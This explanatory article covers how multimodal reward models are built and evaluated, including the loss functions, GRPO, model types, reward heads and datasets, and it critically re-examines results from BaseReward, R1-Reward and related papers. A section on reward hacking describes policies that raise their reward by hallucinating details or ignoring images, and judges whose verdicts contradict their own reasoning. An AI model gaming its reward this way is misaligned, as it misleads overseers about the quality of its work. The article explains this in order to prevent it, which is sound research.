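# Building robust reward models for multimodal AI, and whether the guidance holds beyond static benchmarks

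## What is a multimodal reward model, and how is it judged?

A multimodal reward model is a machine learning model that scores the outputs of an AI system that handles images, video or audio as well as text. The score stands in for a person's judgement of how good an output is. Developers use it to train the system or to choose among several of its outputs. Much of the research concerns vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, but *MSRL* (2026), a paper on training reward models at scale, applies the definition equally to generated images and video.

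The idea comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons when nobody can write a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Christiano and colleagues, who trained game-playing and robotic agents from human preferences in 2017. Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to large language models in 2022 with InstructGPT. Most later projects have kept their three stages: train a model on demonstrations, collect comparisons and train a reward model on them, then optimise the original model against the reward model's scores. The model that produces the scored outputs is called the policy.

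A reward model might be given a photo of two mugs and a bowl of oranges on a kitchen table, the question "What is on the table?", and two responses to score. The first response is "Two mugs and a bowl of oranges." The second is "A relaxed breakfast for two, with mugs of coffee, a bowl of fresh oranges and a folded newspaper," but there is no newspaper in the photo. The second response is more polished, and someone who could not see the photo might well choose it. A useful reward model scores the first response higher, which it can do reliably only if the score depends on the image.

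### From comparisons to scores

The basic data are preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt (here the photo together with the question) and a label marking the better one. The label may come from a person, a known correct answer or another model's judgement (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench 2*, 2025). Labels for image tasks are expensive and often conflict, so in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), Li, Fan and colleagues looked for a way to do without human labels.

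According to Li and colleagues, the standard reward model design for vision-language models is the scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number. Other types write a critique or a verdict first. To build a scalar reward model, developers take a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone, and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a reward head, a small network that turns the backbone's internal state into a score.

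At the start those scores are arbitrary. Training gives them meaning by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength *p* and puts the probability that item *i* beats item *j* at *p*_i / (*p*_i + *p*_j). If one writes each strength as e^*r*, where *r* can be any number, the probability becomes sigmoid(*r*_i − *r*_j). The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), squeezes any number *z* into the range from 0 to 1. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the derivation. With *r*_w for the score of the preferred response (the winner) and *r*_l for the score of the other (the loser), training minimises this quantity, averaged over all the preference pairs:

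loss = −log sigmoid(*r*_w − *r*_l)

Suppose the plain response about the kitchen table scores 2.0 and the newspaper response scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and its sigmoid is 0.82, so the reward model gives the label an 82% probability, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are reversed, the difference is −1.5, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The size of the correction depends on the steepness of the loss, which equals one minus the label's probability. This is 0.18 when the order is right and 0.82 when it is wrong, so a pair in the wrong order has a larger effect on training.

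Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5 and the loss is still 0.20. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so one can add a different constant to all the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. As Li and colleagues put it, a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts or across versions of the reward model. If the plain kitchen response scores 2.0 and a response about a chest X-ray scores 3.0, the training gives no reason to think the X-ray response is better. A rule such as "discard everything below 1.0" is unjustified for the same reason.

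### Picking an answer, or training on the score

Best-of-N is the simpler use of a finished reward model. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In the example above, N is 2 and the user gets the plain response. As Lambert points out, the procedure doesn't change the policy, so the next batch of samples is just as likely to include a newspaper. It also requires N generations for every question.

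Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in text. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an extra network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO avoids the memory use of that network by comparing each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. In *BaseReward*, a study of how to build multimodal reward models, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a vision-language model.

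GRPO begins by sampling a group of responses to one prompt from the current policy. The group had 64 members in *DeepSeekMath* and 8 in the runs by Zhang and colleagues; here it has 4. The reward model scores each response. From every score the algorithm subtracts the mean of the group, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

advantage_i = (*r*_i − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

For the kitchen photo, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.79, this gives:

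| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugs and a bowl of oranges. | 2.0 | +1.0 | +1.26 |
| Mugs and some fruit. | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.63 |
| A relaxed breakfast for two, with […] a folded newspaper. | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.63 |
| A vase of flowers. | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.26 |

The algorithm then assigns each response's advantage to every token (word or word fragment) in it, whether or not that part of the response is correct. The newspaper response mentions the oranges correctly, but those words get the same −0.63 as the newspaper does. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely in that context and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the policy from moving too far, it clips the credit it gives for a change in any token's probability and applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen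 reference copy. The policy then samples new groups, and the process repeats.

Subtracting the mean removes any constant the reward model adds for that prompt, so GRPO works well with Bradley-Terry scores. (With 10 added to all four rewards, the mean is 11.0 and the advantages do not change.) Dividing by the standard deviation is more awkward, and even the convention for computing it matters a little. If one divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation, as statisticians often do for samples, the advantages shrink to 1.10 and 0.55. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the factors that affect the estimate.

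The effect is larger when the scores are close together. Four rewards of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so the outer two get advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, larger than any in the table. Differences in the second decimal place, which may be pure noise, then affect the policy as much as the difference between a right answer and a clearly wrong one. If all four rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt; implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Lambert describes the same bias for questions that a policy gets almost always right or almost always wrong. One proposed variant drops the division by the standard deviation, but it gives less weight to hard questions where only one or two responses in the group succeed, and those may be the most valuable ones to learn from.

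### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes cases where the reward rises while the quality of the work declines.

Suppose the better response in most training pairs was also the more detailed one, and the reward model learned to score detailed responses higher. It might then give the newspaper response 2.5 and the plain one 2.0. Best-of-N would pick the newspaper response. GRPO would do more harm, because it would make such responses more common in the next group, and they would soon mention teaspoons and napkins that aren't on the table either. The average reward would rise throughout, so anyone watching only that curve would think the training was going well.

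*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that correctly answer a question about a diagram from the text alone. Checking only the final answer does not reveal that the model ignored the diagram.

In best-of-N sampling, a larger N makes it more likely that one of the samples is correct, but also that one of them exploits a flaw in the reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested text reward models with up to 32 samples per prompt and found that many of them over-optimised on a programming benchmark, meaning that beyond some point extra samples led to worse picks.

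### Pairwise accuracy and static benchmarks

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it ranks the better response higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on pairs, but some tests are harder to pass by luck. For most of their prompts, Malik and colleagues set one correct response against three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%.

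Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model gets the same credit for scoring the kitchen responses 2.0 and 0.5 as for scoring them 2.0 and 1.99. Razin, Wang and colleagues examine this property in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They argue that accuracy still matters for reward hacking, because the lower it is, the more likely it becomes that a change which raises the reward fails to improve true quality.

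Builders mostly measure accuracy on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled preference pairs. They ultimately want to know whether the reward model produces a good policy, but they rarely test this directly because it requires training a policy with the reward model and then testing that policy. Frick and colleagues call this "prohibitively expensive" as a routine way of comparing reward models. A static benchmark requires no policy training. The reward model scores some thousands of existing responses, and a builder can repeat the test after every design change.

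A benchmark takes few resources to run, but it gives the builder indirect evidence. Razin and colleagues point out that during reinforcement learning the reward model scores the current policy's own responses to the training prompts, whereas a benchmark contains other prompts and, usually, other models' responses. The policy also changes as it trains. If it starts adding newspapers to kitchen tables halfway through the run, a set of pairs assembled a year earlier may contain no examples of this.

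Results from text models suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Frick and colleagues found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on RewardBench, then the main benchmark, correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues, who built RewardBench's successor, warn that choosing the highest-scoring reward model does not guarantee a good policy, because the best choice also depends on the model being trained. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. According to Li and colleagues, people still rely on benchmark accuracy to compare, select and trust multimodal reward models.

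### Why builders wanted a recipe

By 2025, developers of leading vision-language models were using very different reward designs. Seed1.5-VL and Keye-VL used generative reward models, for example, while MiMo-VL used separate reward models for text and images. Zhang and colleagues, who work at ByteDance and four Chinese research institutions, found no systematic study that compared the options under one setup and could show a new team which design choices mattered, so they ran one. Their default setup used about 200,000 preference pairs for training and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the backbone. They then varied the type of reward model, the shape of the reward head, the training data, and the backbone and its size. They built their reward model, BaseReward, from the choices that performed best.

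The study's advice also depends heavily on which tests were practical to run. The researchers compared seven versions of the reward head, eleven training datasets and eight backbones, all on static benchmarks. Citing limits on computing power, they used only one of their reward models in reinforcement learning, to train a small policy with three billion parameters.

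## What type of reward model should one build?

Zhang and colleagues sort existing designs into scalar, critic-based and generative reward models. The differences are easiest to see on a single response, such as the one describing a folded newspaper on the kitchen table.

A scalar reward model gives a response a single number, such as 0.5, without explaining it. If the number is wrong, the builder has little information for working out why.

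A critic-based reward model first writes a critique, such as "The mugs and oranges are correct, but there is no newspaper in the photo." A reward head then turns this text into a number. The builder can read and check the critique. But the score is unlikely to be more accurate than the critique, so if the critique misses the newspaper error, the reward head probably will too.

A generative reward model has no reward head. It usually reads two responses and writes which one is better. Seed1.5-VL's version writes only "1" or "2". *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model of the same name that writes out a comparison before giving its verdict. Neither model can score a single response, so the user has to compare the newspaper response with several others and count its wins.

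*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts the runs that each type of reward model needs to rank four responses. A scalar model needs four. A critic-based model needs eight, because it runs once to write each critique and again to score it. A generative model that compares pairs needs six, one per pair. Runs that generate text are also slower, because the model must produce it one token at a time, whereas a scalar model processes a whole response in one step. Comparing pairs becomes a heavy computational burden in GRPO, because the number of pairs grows from 6 for four responses to 120 for sixteen.

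Showing a generative reward model all four responses at once saves runs but can lower its accuracy. Yang, Ma and colleagues tested this by having models pick the best of four answers about an image, where guessing would give 25%. R1-Reward's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 40.0%. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, stayed at about 87%, so the problem seems to come from R1-Reward's training on pairs.

### A comparison on equal terms

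To compare the types fairly, Zhang and colleagues trained them all in their default setup, with the same 200,000 or so pairs and the same backbone. Where a type needed examples of critiques or reasoning, GPT-4o wrote them. The tests were two static benchmarks. Multimodal RewardBench has 5,000 pairs on subjects that include maths, coding and safety, and VL-RewardBench covers general questions, reasoning and hallucination (describing things that are not there). The scores are averages over each benchmark's categories, in per cent:

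| Reward model | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 64.5 | 75.6 |
| Critic-based | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| Generative, verdict only, no training | 64.4 | 53.1 |
| Generative, verdict only, trained | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| R1-Reward before reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 64.1 |
| R1-Reward | 82.2 | 71.4 |

In the original table, the "Overall" column is next to the Multimodal RewardBench scores and is easy to mistake for them. It appears to be the mean of the two benchmarks, except in the critic-based row, which lists 60.4 where the mean would be 63.3. R1-Reward leads the scalar model by about 7 points in this column (76.8 to 70.0), but by almost 18 on Multimodal RewardBench.

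The scalar model came first on VL-RewardBench but fourth of six on the other benchmark, and even the trained verdict-only model had a slightly higher mean. Zhang and colleagues chose the scalar type anyway, partly because it is simpler and needs less compute during reinforcement learning. That reason is sound, given the number of runs above.

The paper also argues that the generative models' advantage was mostly in safety and coding, that it came from knowledge already in the backbone, and that a scalar model might catch up with more training data on those subjects. The category scores support only part of this. Safety and coding account for about 12 points of R1-Reward's 18-point lead over the scalar model on Multimodal RewardBench. Without those two categories, R1-Reward still leads by 79.2 to 71.9 and is ahead in every remaining category. The paper describes the scalar model as comparable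 or better on general questions and hallucination, but that fits R1-Reward before reinforcement learning better than the finished model, which scored 85.7 on hallucination against the scalar model's 78.4.

The finished BaseReward is a further test because it is a scalar model trained on 2.8 million pairs, about 14 times as many as the scalar model in the comparison. Its safety score rose from 42.9 to 81.5, and it nearly matched R1-Reward in maths. In coding it scored 50.3, one point more than the earlier scalar model, while R1-Reward scored 79.6. Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of coding pairs in their training data. That can't be the whole explanation, since R1-Reward learned from the same 200,000 pairs as the earlier scalar model. R1-Reward scored 57.4 on coding before reinforcement learning, so most of its lead appeared during that stage. Writing out the steps may help with checking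 code.

With the extra data, each type leads on a different benchmark by about ten points. R1-Reward scores 82.2 to BaseReward's 72.8 on Multimodal RewardBench, and BaseReward scores 82.2 to R1-Reward's 71.9 on VL-RewardBench (counting all pairs equally).

*MSRL* includes a second like-for-like comparison, using InternVL3.5 as the backbone and training data without written reasoning. At four billion parameters, the scalar model scored 0.7 points higher than the generative one on VL-RewardBench and 1.9 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench, but at eight billion it scored 2.3 and 1.3 points lower. It therefore seems to matter little whether the model writes its verdict or outputs a score. The large gains come when the model also reasons in writing and has been trained with reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning.

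### The reward head

A builder who settles on a scalar model still has to design the reward head. The simplest head is a single linear layer, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the backbone's final internal state, *h*. A two-layer head first computes many such sums, passes each through an activation function, and takes a weighted sum of the results:

*r* = **w** · SiLU(**W***h* + **b**) + *c*

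Here **W**, **w**, **b** and *c* are values that the head learns. SiLU is an activation function that multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, so large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones come out close to zero. Zhang and colleagues compared seven heads, with these results on VL-RewardBench:

| Layers | Activation | Reasoning | Hallucination | General | All pairs |
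|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 64.5 | 67.4 | 79.1 | 71.2 |
| 2 | none | 66.3 | 68.8 | 77.9 | 71.7 |
| 2 | Tanh | 64.5 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 74.8 |
| 2 | SiLU | 67.9 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
| 3 | SiLU | 67.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 71.4 |
| 4 | SiLU | 65.4 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 69.1 |
| 5 | SiLU | 66.7 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 73.5 |

They concluded that a head with two layers and SiLU works best. That head had the top score, but the other scores don't follow the pattern one would expect around an optimum. If larger heads did worse because they are harder to train, five layers should score below four, but they scored 4.4 points higher. Nearly all the variation is in hallucination scores, which range over 16 points, while reasoning and general scores stay within a band of two to four.

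The paper reports one score per head, so it doesn't directly measure how much a score would change if one trained the same head again, but two comparisons give an indirect indication. Without an activation function, a second layer adds nothing to what the head can compute, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Yet the two heads without activation scored 87.1 and 90.0 on a third benchmark, MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Several of the paper's experiments also include what seems to be the same two-layer SiLU model, trained on the same data, with scores of 92.9 and 89.4 on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, and 49.3 and 57.2 on the coding questions of Multimodal RewardBench. Differences of three points, and in some categories eight, may well be noise.

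Yang, Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on another backbone, Molmo2-4B, and averaged the scores over six benchmarks. Two layers with SiLU again came first with 64.8, but a single linear layer scored 64.0. Tanh, the runner-up in the BaseReward study, came last with 60.5. The researchers present this as the same finding, though a 0.8-point lead is a much weaker result than a 5.3-point lead.

Two layers with SiLU is a sensible default, then, since it costs almost nothing and came first both times. Whether three layers would really be worse is unclear, and a builder shouldn't count on gaining five points. (Both studies read the final layer of the backbone, although a head can also read a middle one.)

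The choice of head also affects how the types of reward model compare. The scalar type won only on VL-RewardBench, where its score of 75.6 matches the category average of the two-layer SiLU head. With a single linear layer, which most earlier scalar models used, that average was 70.3, so the scalar type would have lost narrowly to R1-Reward, which scored 71.4.

### Two corrections to leave out

Zhang and colleagues tested two common additions to the training of scalar models. Zero-centring adds a penalty to the loss:

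loss = −log sigmoid(*r*_w − *r*_l) + λ(*r*_w + *r*_l)²

The penalty is zero when the two scores in a pair add up to zero, and the weight λ sets its strength. The penalty is meant to fix the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves open. In the kitchen example, the scores of 2.0 and 0.5 add up to 2.5, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.625, about three times the ranking loss. Scores of 0.75 and −0.75 would remove the penalty without changing the difference between them.

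Most benchmark scores fell as the researchers raised λ from 0 to 0.1, even though the penalty seems harmless. One plausible reason is that the same response can win one pair and lose another. If A beats B and B beats C, the penalty pulls B's score below zero in the first pair and above zero in the second.

Length normalisation addresses the tendency of reward models to give long responses higher scores. It divides each score by the logarithm of the response's length:

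*r*′ = *r* / log(length + 1)

The divisor is 3.0 for a response of 19 tokens and 5.0 for one of 147. If both responses have a raw score of 3.0, their corrected scores are 1.0 and 0.6, so the longer one scores lower, as intended. If both have a raw score of −3.0, their corrected scores are −1.0 and −0.6, so the longer one scores higher. Since the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, it is hard to see why this correction should work reliably. It brought no improvement in the test.

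The advice is to use neither correction. The evidence supports this for benchmark accuracy, but a test on fixed pairs cannot show whether either correction would help against a policy that has started to exploit the reward model.

### How R1-Reward learned to reason

R1-Reward and BaseReward have overlapping teams and the same first author, Yi-Fan Zhang. R1-Reward treats judging as a task with a right answer. The model takes a question and two responses, reasons in writing, and ends with "1" or "2". It receives a reward if its verdict matches the label.

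Zhang, Lu and colleagues collected about 200,000 preference pairs, roughly half of them with human labels, and had GPT-4o write a comparison for each, with up to three attempts to reach the labelled verdict. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate these comparisons so that it would learn the format and the basics of the task, because reinforcement learning from scratch had given poor and unstable results. For reinforcement learning, they kept only the hard pairs, which GPT-4o had misjudged on its first attempt. On four GPUs, the imitation stage took 8 hours and the reinforcement learning took 12.

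The first problem they met was that the model's verdicts sometimes contradicted its reasoning. It would argue that response 2 was better and then answer "1". When "1" happened to be the label, the reward reinforced the contradiction. So they had a second vision-language model check whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, and used this reward:

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

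If each part is either 0 or 1, a correct and consistent verdict in the right format earns 2.0, and a correct verdict that contradicts the reasoning earns 1.5. A wrong verdict earns 0.5 at most, even if it is consistent with the reasoning. Simply adding the three parts could have rewarded the model for arguing coherently towards wrong answers.

Training was also unstable with Reinforce++, an existing algorithm that normalises advantages over a whole batch. Training collapsed after about 150 steps, and the model wrote garbled text up to the length limit. The modified algorithm, StableReinforce, makes two numerical changes.

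One problem arises when a token's probability has changed a great deal since the model generated the sample. If its log-probability has risen from −10 to −0.1, the ratio of the new probability to the old one is e^9.9, or about 20,000. Standard clipping limits how much an update can gain from such a ratio, but it does not limit the loss when the advantage is negative, so this one token can outweigh thousands of others. StableReinforce keeps the ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 by limiting the difference in log-probabilities before computing the exponential, which also prevents numerical overflow.

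The other change deals with batches where almost every verdict is correct. In a batch with 255 rewards of 1 and a single 0, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the one failure an advantage of about −16. StableReinforce sets any advantage beyond ±3 to zero, which keeps training steady, but the model then learns nothing from the only mistake in that batch.

On VL-RewardBench, the model scored 64.8% after imitation alone and 71.9% after reinforcement learning with StableReinforce. Both changes contributed to the gain, since the model scored only 67.4% without the limit on ratios and 69.0% without the filter on advantages. Reinforcement learning also shortened the model's responses by about 15%.

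Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that R1-Reward improves on the previous best models by 8.4% on VL-RewardBench and 14.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. The second figure is relative; the gain is about 10 points, from 71.9 to 82.2. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a single verdict from R1-Reward was right 80.6% of the time, a little less often than the best earlier models. Taking the majority of 15 verdicts raised accuracy to 86.5% on that benchmark and 76.5% on VL-RewardBench, but took 15 times as much computation.

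The team also found that at least one of 15 verdicts was correct for nearly every pair. Because there are only two possible verdicts, 15 coin flips would include at least one correct verdict 99.997% of the time. The finding therefore doesn't support the team's interpretation that the model could in principle judge every pair correctly.

The comparison between the two types depends on how good the scalar model is. *R1-Reward* includes a scalar model with a two-layer head, trained on the same 200,000 pairs with the same backbone, which scored 56.4% on VL-RewardBench. What looks like the same design scored 76.5% in *BaseReward*. The R1-Reward results are the same in both papers, so the ranking of the two types on this benchmark reversed only because the scalar model improved by 20 points. Neither paper explains the difference, though settings such as the learning rate or the activation function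 might account for it. This difference is far larger than the gap between the types, so it should temper any claim that one type beats another.

*MSRL* adds evidence that reinforcement learning helps generative models on other backbones. Its training starts with 400,000 text-only preference pairs, continues with 20,000 multimodal pairs in which captions replace the images, and ends with 20,000 pairs that include the images. The eight-billion-parameter generative model rose from 66.6 to 75.9 on VL-RewardBench and from 76.2 to 80.5 on Multimodal RewardBench. Without the text-only stage, its VL-RewardBench score was 68.8. But the scalar model was not trained on the 400,000 text pairs, so it is unclear how much of the generative model's lead over it is due to reasoning and how much to data.

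Scalar reward models remain the practical choice inside a training loop, and their benchmark scores are good enough to justify using them. A team that wants to filter a dataset once, especially one with a lot of code, can use a slower model like R1-Reward and will probably get better labels.

### Reasoning during training only

Several designs from 2026 try to avoid the choice. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, use written critiques to train a scalar model and then stop writing. Their model has one backbone with two heads. A reward head learns to rank, and a language head learns to write critiques, with this combined loss:

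total loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × language loss

The language head is off at inference, so scoring takes the same compute as with any other scalar model. Learning to explain a judgement is meant to change the backbone's internal state in ways that also help the reward head.

The team tested this on image editing, where the reward model judges whether an edited picture follows an instruction. GPT-5 wrote critiques for 200,000 training samples. On two benchmarks for this task, EditReward-Bench and MMRB2, accuracy was 79.2% and 65.2% with ranking alone (α = 0), and 85.1% and 69.3% at α = 0.7. GPT-5 scored 75.5% and 61.9%, so the reward model did more than imitate GPT-5.

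The best part of the paper is a set of controls that test whether any extra text would have had the same effect. When the researchers paired each critique with the wrong sample, accuracy on EditReward-Bench fell to 68.3%, well below ranking alone. Captions that described the pictures without judging them gave 82.3%, more than half of the full gain, so a good part of the benefit seems to come from learning to describe what is in the pictures. GPT-5 had access to each sample's assigned score when it wrote the critiques, but critiques written without the scores still gave 84.0%, which suggests that leaked scores were not the main cause of the gain.

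Yang, Long and colleagues then used the reward model to train OmniGen2, an image editor, by reinforcement learning. OmniGen2's score rose from 6.42 to 7.42 on the editing benchmark GEdit-Bench and from 3.44 to 3.94 on ImageEdit-Bench. With a reward model that had learned from ranking alone, the scores reached 7.24 and 3.67. Three repeats of the training gave similar gains. A stronger editor improved much less, by 0.12 and 0.08 points. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for judging answers to questions about images, which is what BaseReward and R1-Reward do.

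*You Only Judge Once* takes up another advantage of generative models, that they process competing responses together. Yang, Ma and colleagues put all the responses to a prompt into one sequence and compute a score at the end of each response. Training raises the best response's score relative to the rest, and with two responses the loss is identical to Bradley-Terry. Because the model processes the image or video once instead of once per response, scoring four responses was up to 3.9 times faster with video and about twice as fast with images.

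The effect of joint scoring on accuracy depended on the backbone. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks and separate scoring 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, but separate scoring was ahead on all three benchmarks of image pairs. In joint scoring, the model can compare each response with the ones before it but not the ones after it, so it scores the first response without any comparison. The team shuffled the responses during training to keep the model from favouring a position. When they used each version as the reward in GRPO, the policy's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended conversation about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with joint scoring and to 55.8% with separate scoring.

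*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) applies a similar idea to the policy's reasoning. A policy rewarded only for its final answer can get full reward for a correct answer that contradicts its own reasoning, much as R1-Reward did before the consistency check. The study compared scalar scores for each reasoning step with written judgements by a language model. A reward based on ranking a group of responses worked better than any other method it tested. GRPO can use such a ranking directly.

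## Which data, base model and size work best?

Zhang and colleagues compared eleven preference datasets by training a separate scalar reward model on each. All the models used the Qwen2.5-VL-7B backbone and the two-layer SiLU head, so the differences in their scores come mainly from the data. The last column of the table averages the scores on two text-only benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. All scores are percentages, and guessing would give about 50%.

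| Training data | Content | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Text tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | images and text | 200,000 | 75.6 | 89.4 | 61.7 | 71.2 |
| MMPR | images and text | 2 million | 78.7 | 64.1 | 69.8 | 64.7 |
| RLAIF-V | images and text | 83,000 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 65.3 | 67.1 |
| Omni-Align | images and text | 120,000 | 46.0 | 61.8 | 30.4 | 60.3 |
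| MMIF | images and text | 22,000 | 43.2 | 64.9 | 37.0 | 57.6 |
| Mixed small sets | text only | 63,000 | 65.6 | 84.7 | 71.4 | 65.1 |
| Olmo-2 | text only | 378,000 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| Ultra-All | text only | 300,000 | 57.1 | 82.3 | 71.1 | 75.3 |
| Ultra-Hard | text only | 63,000 | 56.1 | 82.3 | 68.4 | 76.9 |
| Tulu-3 | text only | 65,000 | 55.1 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 71.2 |
| SHP | text only | 348,000 | 35.9 | 68.2 | 55.9 | 61.8 |

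MMIF, Omni-Align and SHP helped little. SHP has more than five times as many pairs as Ultra-Hard but led to lower scores on every test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such datasets lack variety or have poor labels. A model that scores far below 50% has learned a preference that often contradicts the benchmark's labels.

RLAIF-V and MMPR were very good training data for detecting hallucinations. The models trained on them scored 92.4% and 95.5% on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, against 78.4% with the R1-Reward data, although an overlap between training and test sources may explain part of this. But both models scored just under 50% on the Multimodal RewardBench pairs that test general human preference. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the model trained on MMPR's two million pairs did slightly worse than the one trained on MMIF's 22,000.

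The R1-Reward data gave the best reasoning scores and by far the best result on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. (They include pairs from the MM-RLHF project, which also built that benchmark.)

No dataset helped much with coding. The R1-Reward data scored highest at 57.2%, followed by Ultra-Hard at 53.4%, and the other reported scores fell between 41.8% and 49.0%. The mixed set includes comparisons from swe-arena, a source of programming tasks, but scored only 48.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that specialised tasks need their own training data.

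### Does text-only data help a model judge answers about images?

The study's most surprising claim is that text-only pairs improve multimodal judging. Zhang and colleagues report a multimodal average of 71.5 for the text-only Ultra-Hard and 64.0 for MMPR, though MMPR has images and about thirty times as many pairs. These averages don't match the scores in the table. The plain mean of the three multimodal accuracies is 68.9 for Ultra-Hard and 70.9 for MMPR, which puts MMPR ahead.

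An average hides large differences between benchmarks. Ultra-Hard leads MMPR by 18 points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, trails it by almost 23 on VL-RewardBench and is about level on Multimodal RewardBench. A builder who used only one of these benchmarks could conclude that text-only data is better than MMPR, worse or about as good, depending on the benchmark.

The paper also reports a clear advantage for text-only data on Multimodal RewardBench and attributes it to the maths and safety content of those sets. The maths explanation is doubtful, because the text-only sets scored 72.8% to 76.7% on maths, below the R1-Reward data's 79.0%. On safety, the text-only sets scored 60.2% to 94.7%, well above the R1-Reward data's 38.2%, but MMPR scored higher than any of them, at 97.7%.

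The safety scores are hard to interpret because a large gain may have little to do with how well a model judges safety. Li and colleagues trained small reward heads on Qwen3-VL backbones with one kind of data and scored 99.8% on safety with the two-billion-parameter backbone but 18.7% with the eight-billion-parameter one. They traced the difference to response length, since one head had learned to favor longer responses and the other shorter ones.

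The VL-RewardBench reasoning scores for text-only data are best ignored, because they look like the result of a spreadsheet error. For each of the four text-only sets with a detailed breakdown, the reasoning score equals the mean of the hallucination and general scores, within rounding, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Text-only pairs could still plausibly help, because the backbone learned to process images in pretraining. Preference training mainly has to teach it which answers are better, and sound arithmetic or a sensible refusal looks much the same with or without a picture. But a text-only pair has no image for a response to contradict, and the models trained on such pairs scored only 58% to 63% on hallucination. Such training might also encourage a model to judge by the wording alone.

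Zhang and colleagues trained on each dataset separately, so these runs do not show the effect of adding text-only pairs to multimodal ones. Measuring that effect would require comparing a model trained only on the multimodal datasets with one trained on all the datasets, and the paper does not make this comparison on the multimodal benchmarks.

*MSRL* comes closer to that experiment. It trains a generative model on text-only pairs, then on captions and finally on images. Before reinforcement learning starts, the model learns to imitate 40,000 text-only judgements with written reasons. The parts of the network that process images stay frozen throughout the text-only stage. In the caption stage, GPT-5 supplies the captions, and about one example in six comes from the text-only stage so that the model doesn't forget what it learned there.

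The caption-trained model then writes several judgements for each pair. The researchers discard those that disagree with the majority verdict, choose the most confident of the rest, and train the model to reproduce it with the image in view. Only after this does the model learn from labelled pairs with the images themselves. The researchers removed one step at a time from the eight-billion-parameter version and measured the average on VL-RewardBench:

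| Training | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| All stages | 75.9 |
| Without reinforcement learning on captions | 74.3 |
| Without imitating the caption-based judgements | 73.4 |
| Without the final stage on images | 72.6 |
| Without the text-only stage | 68.8 |
| Ordinary training on the multimodal pairs only | 66.6 |

The text-only stage contributes the most, about 7 points, although the run without it also lacked the 40,000 written judgements. Without the final stage, the model never trains on labelled pairs that include the image, yet it still beats ordinary training by 6 points. These results are much better evidence for text-only data than the separate runs in the BaseReward study, but they come only from benchmarks, because *MSRL* did not use the model to train a policy.

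It is less clear which skills the text data improves most. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the text-only stage raised the score for general questions by almost 13 points and the scores for the other two categories by 4 to 5. In the four-billion-parameter model, the full procedure helped most with hallucination, raising that score from 65.4 to 80.5.

Text-only preference pairs are abundant and cheap, so a builder short of multimodal data has good reason to start with them. But they can't replace pairs that include images if the reward model has to catch responses that mention objects not in the image.

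### How many pairs are enough?

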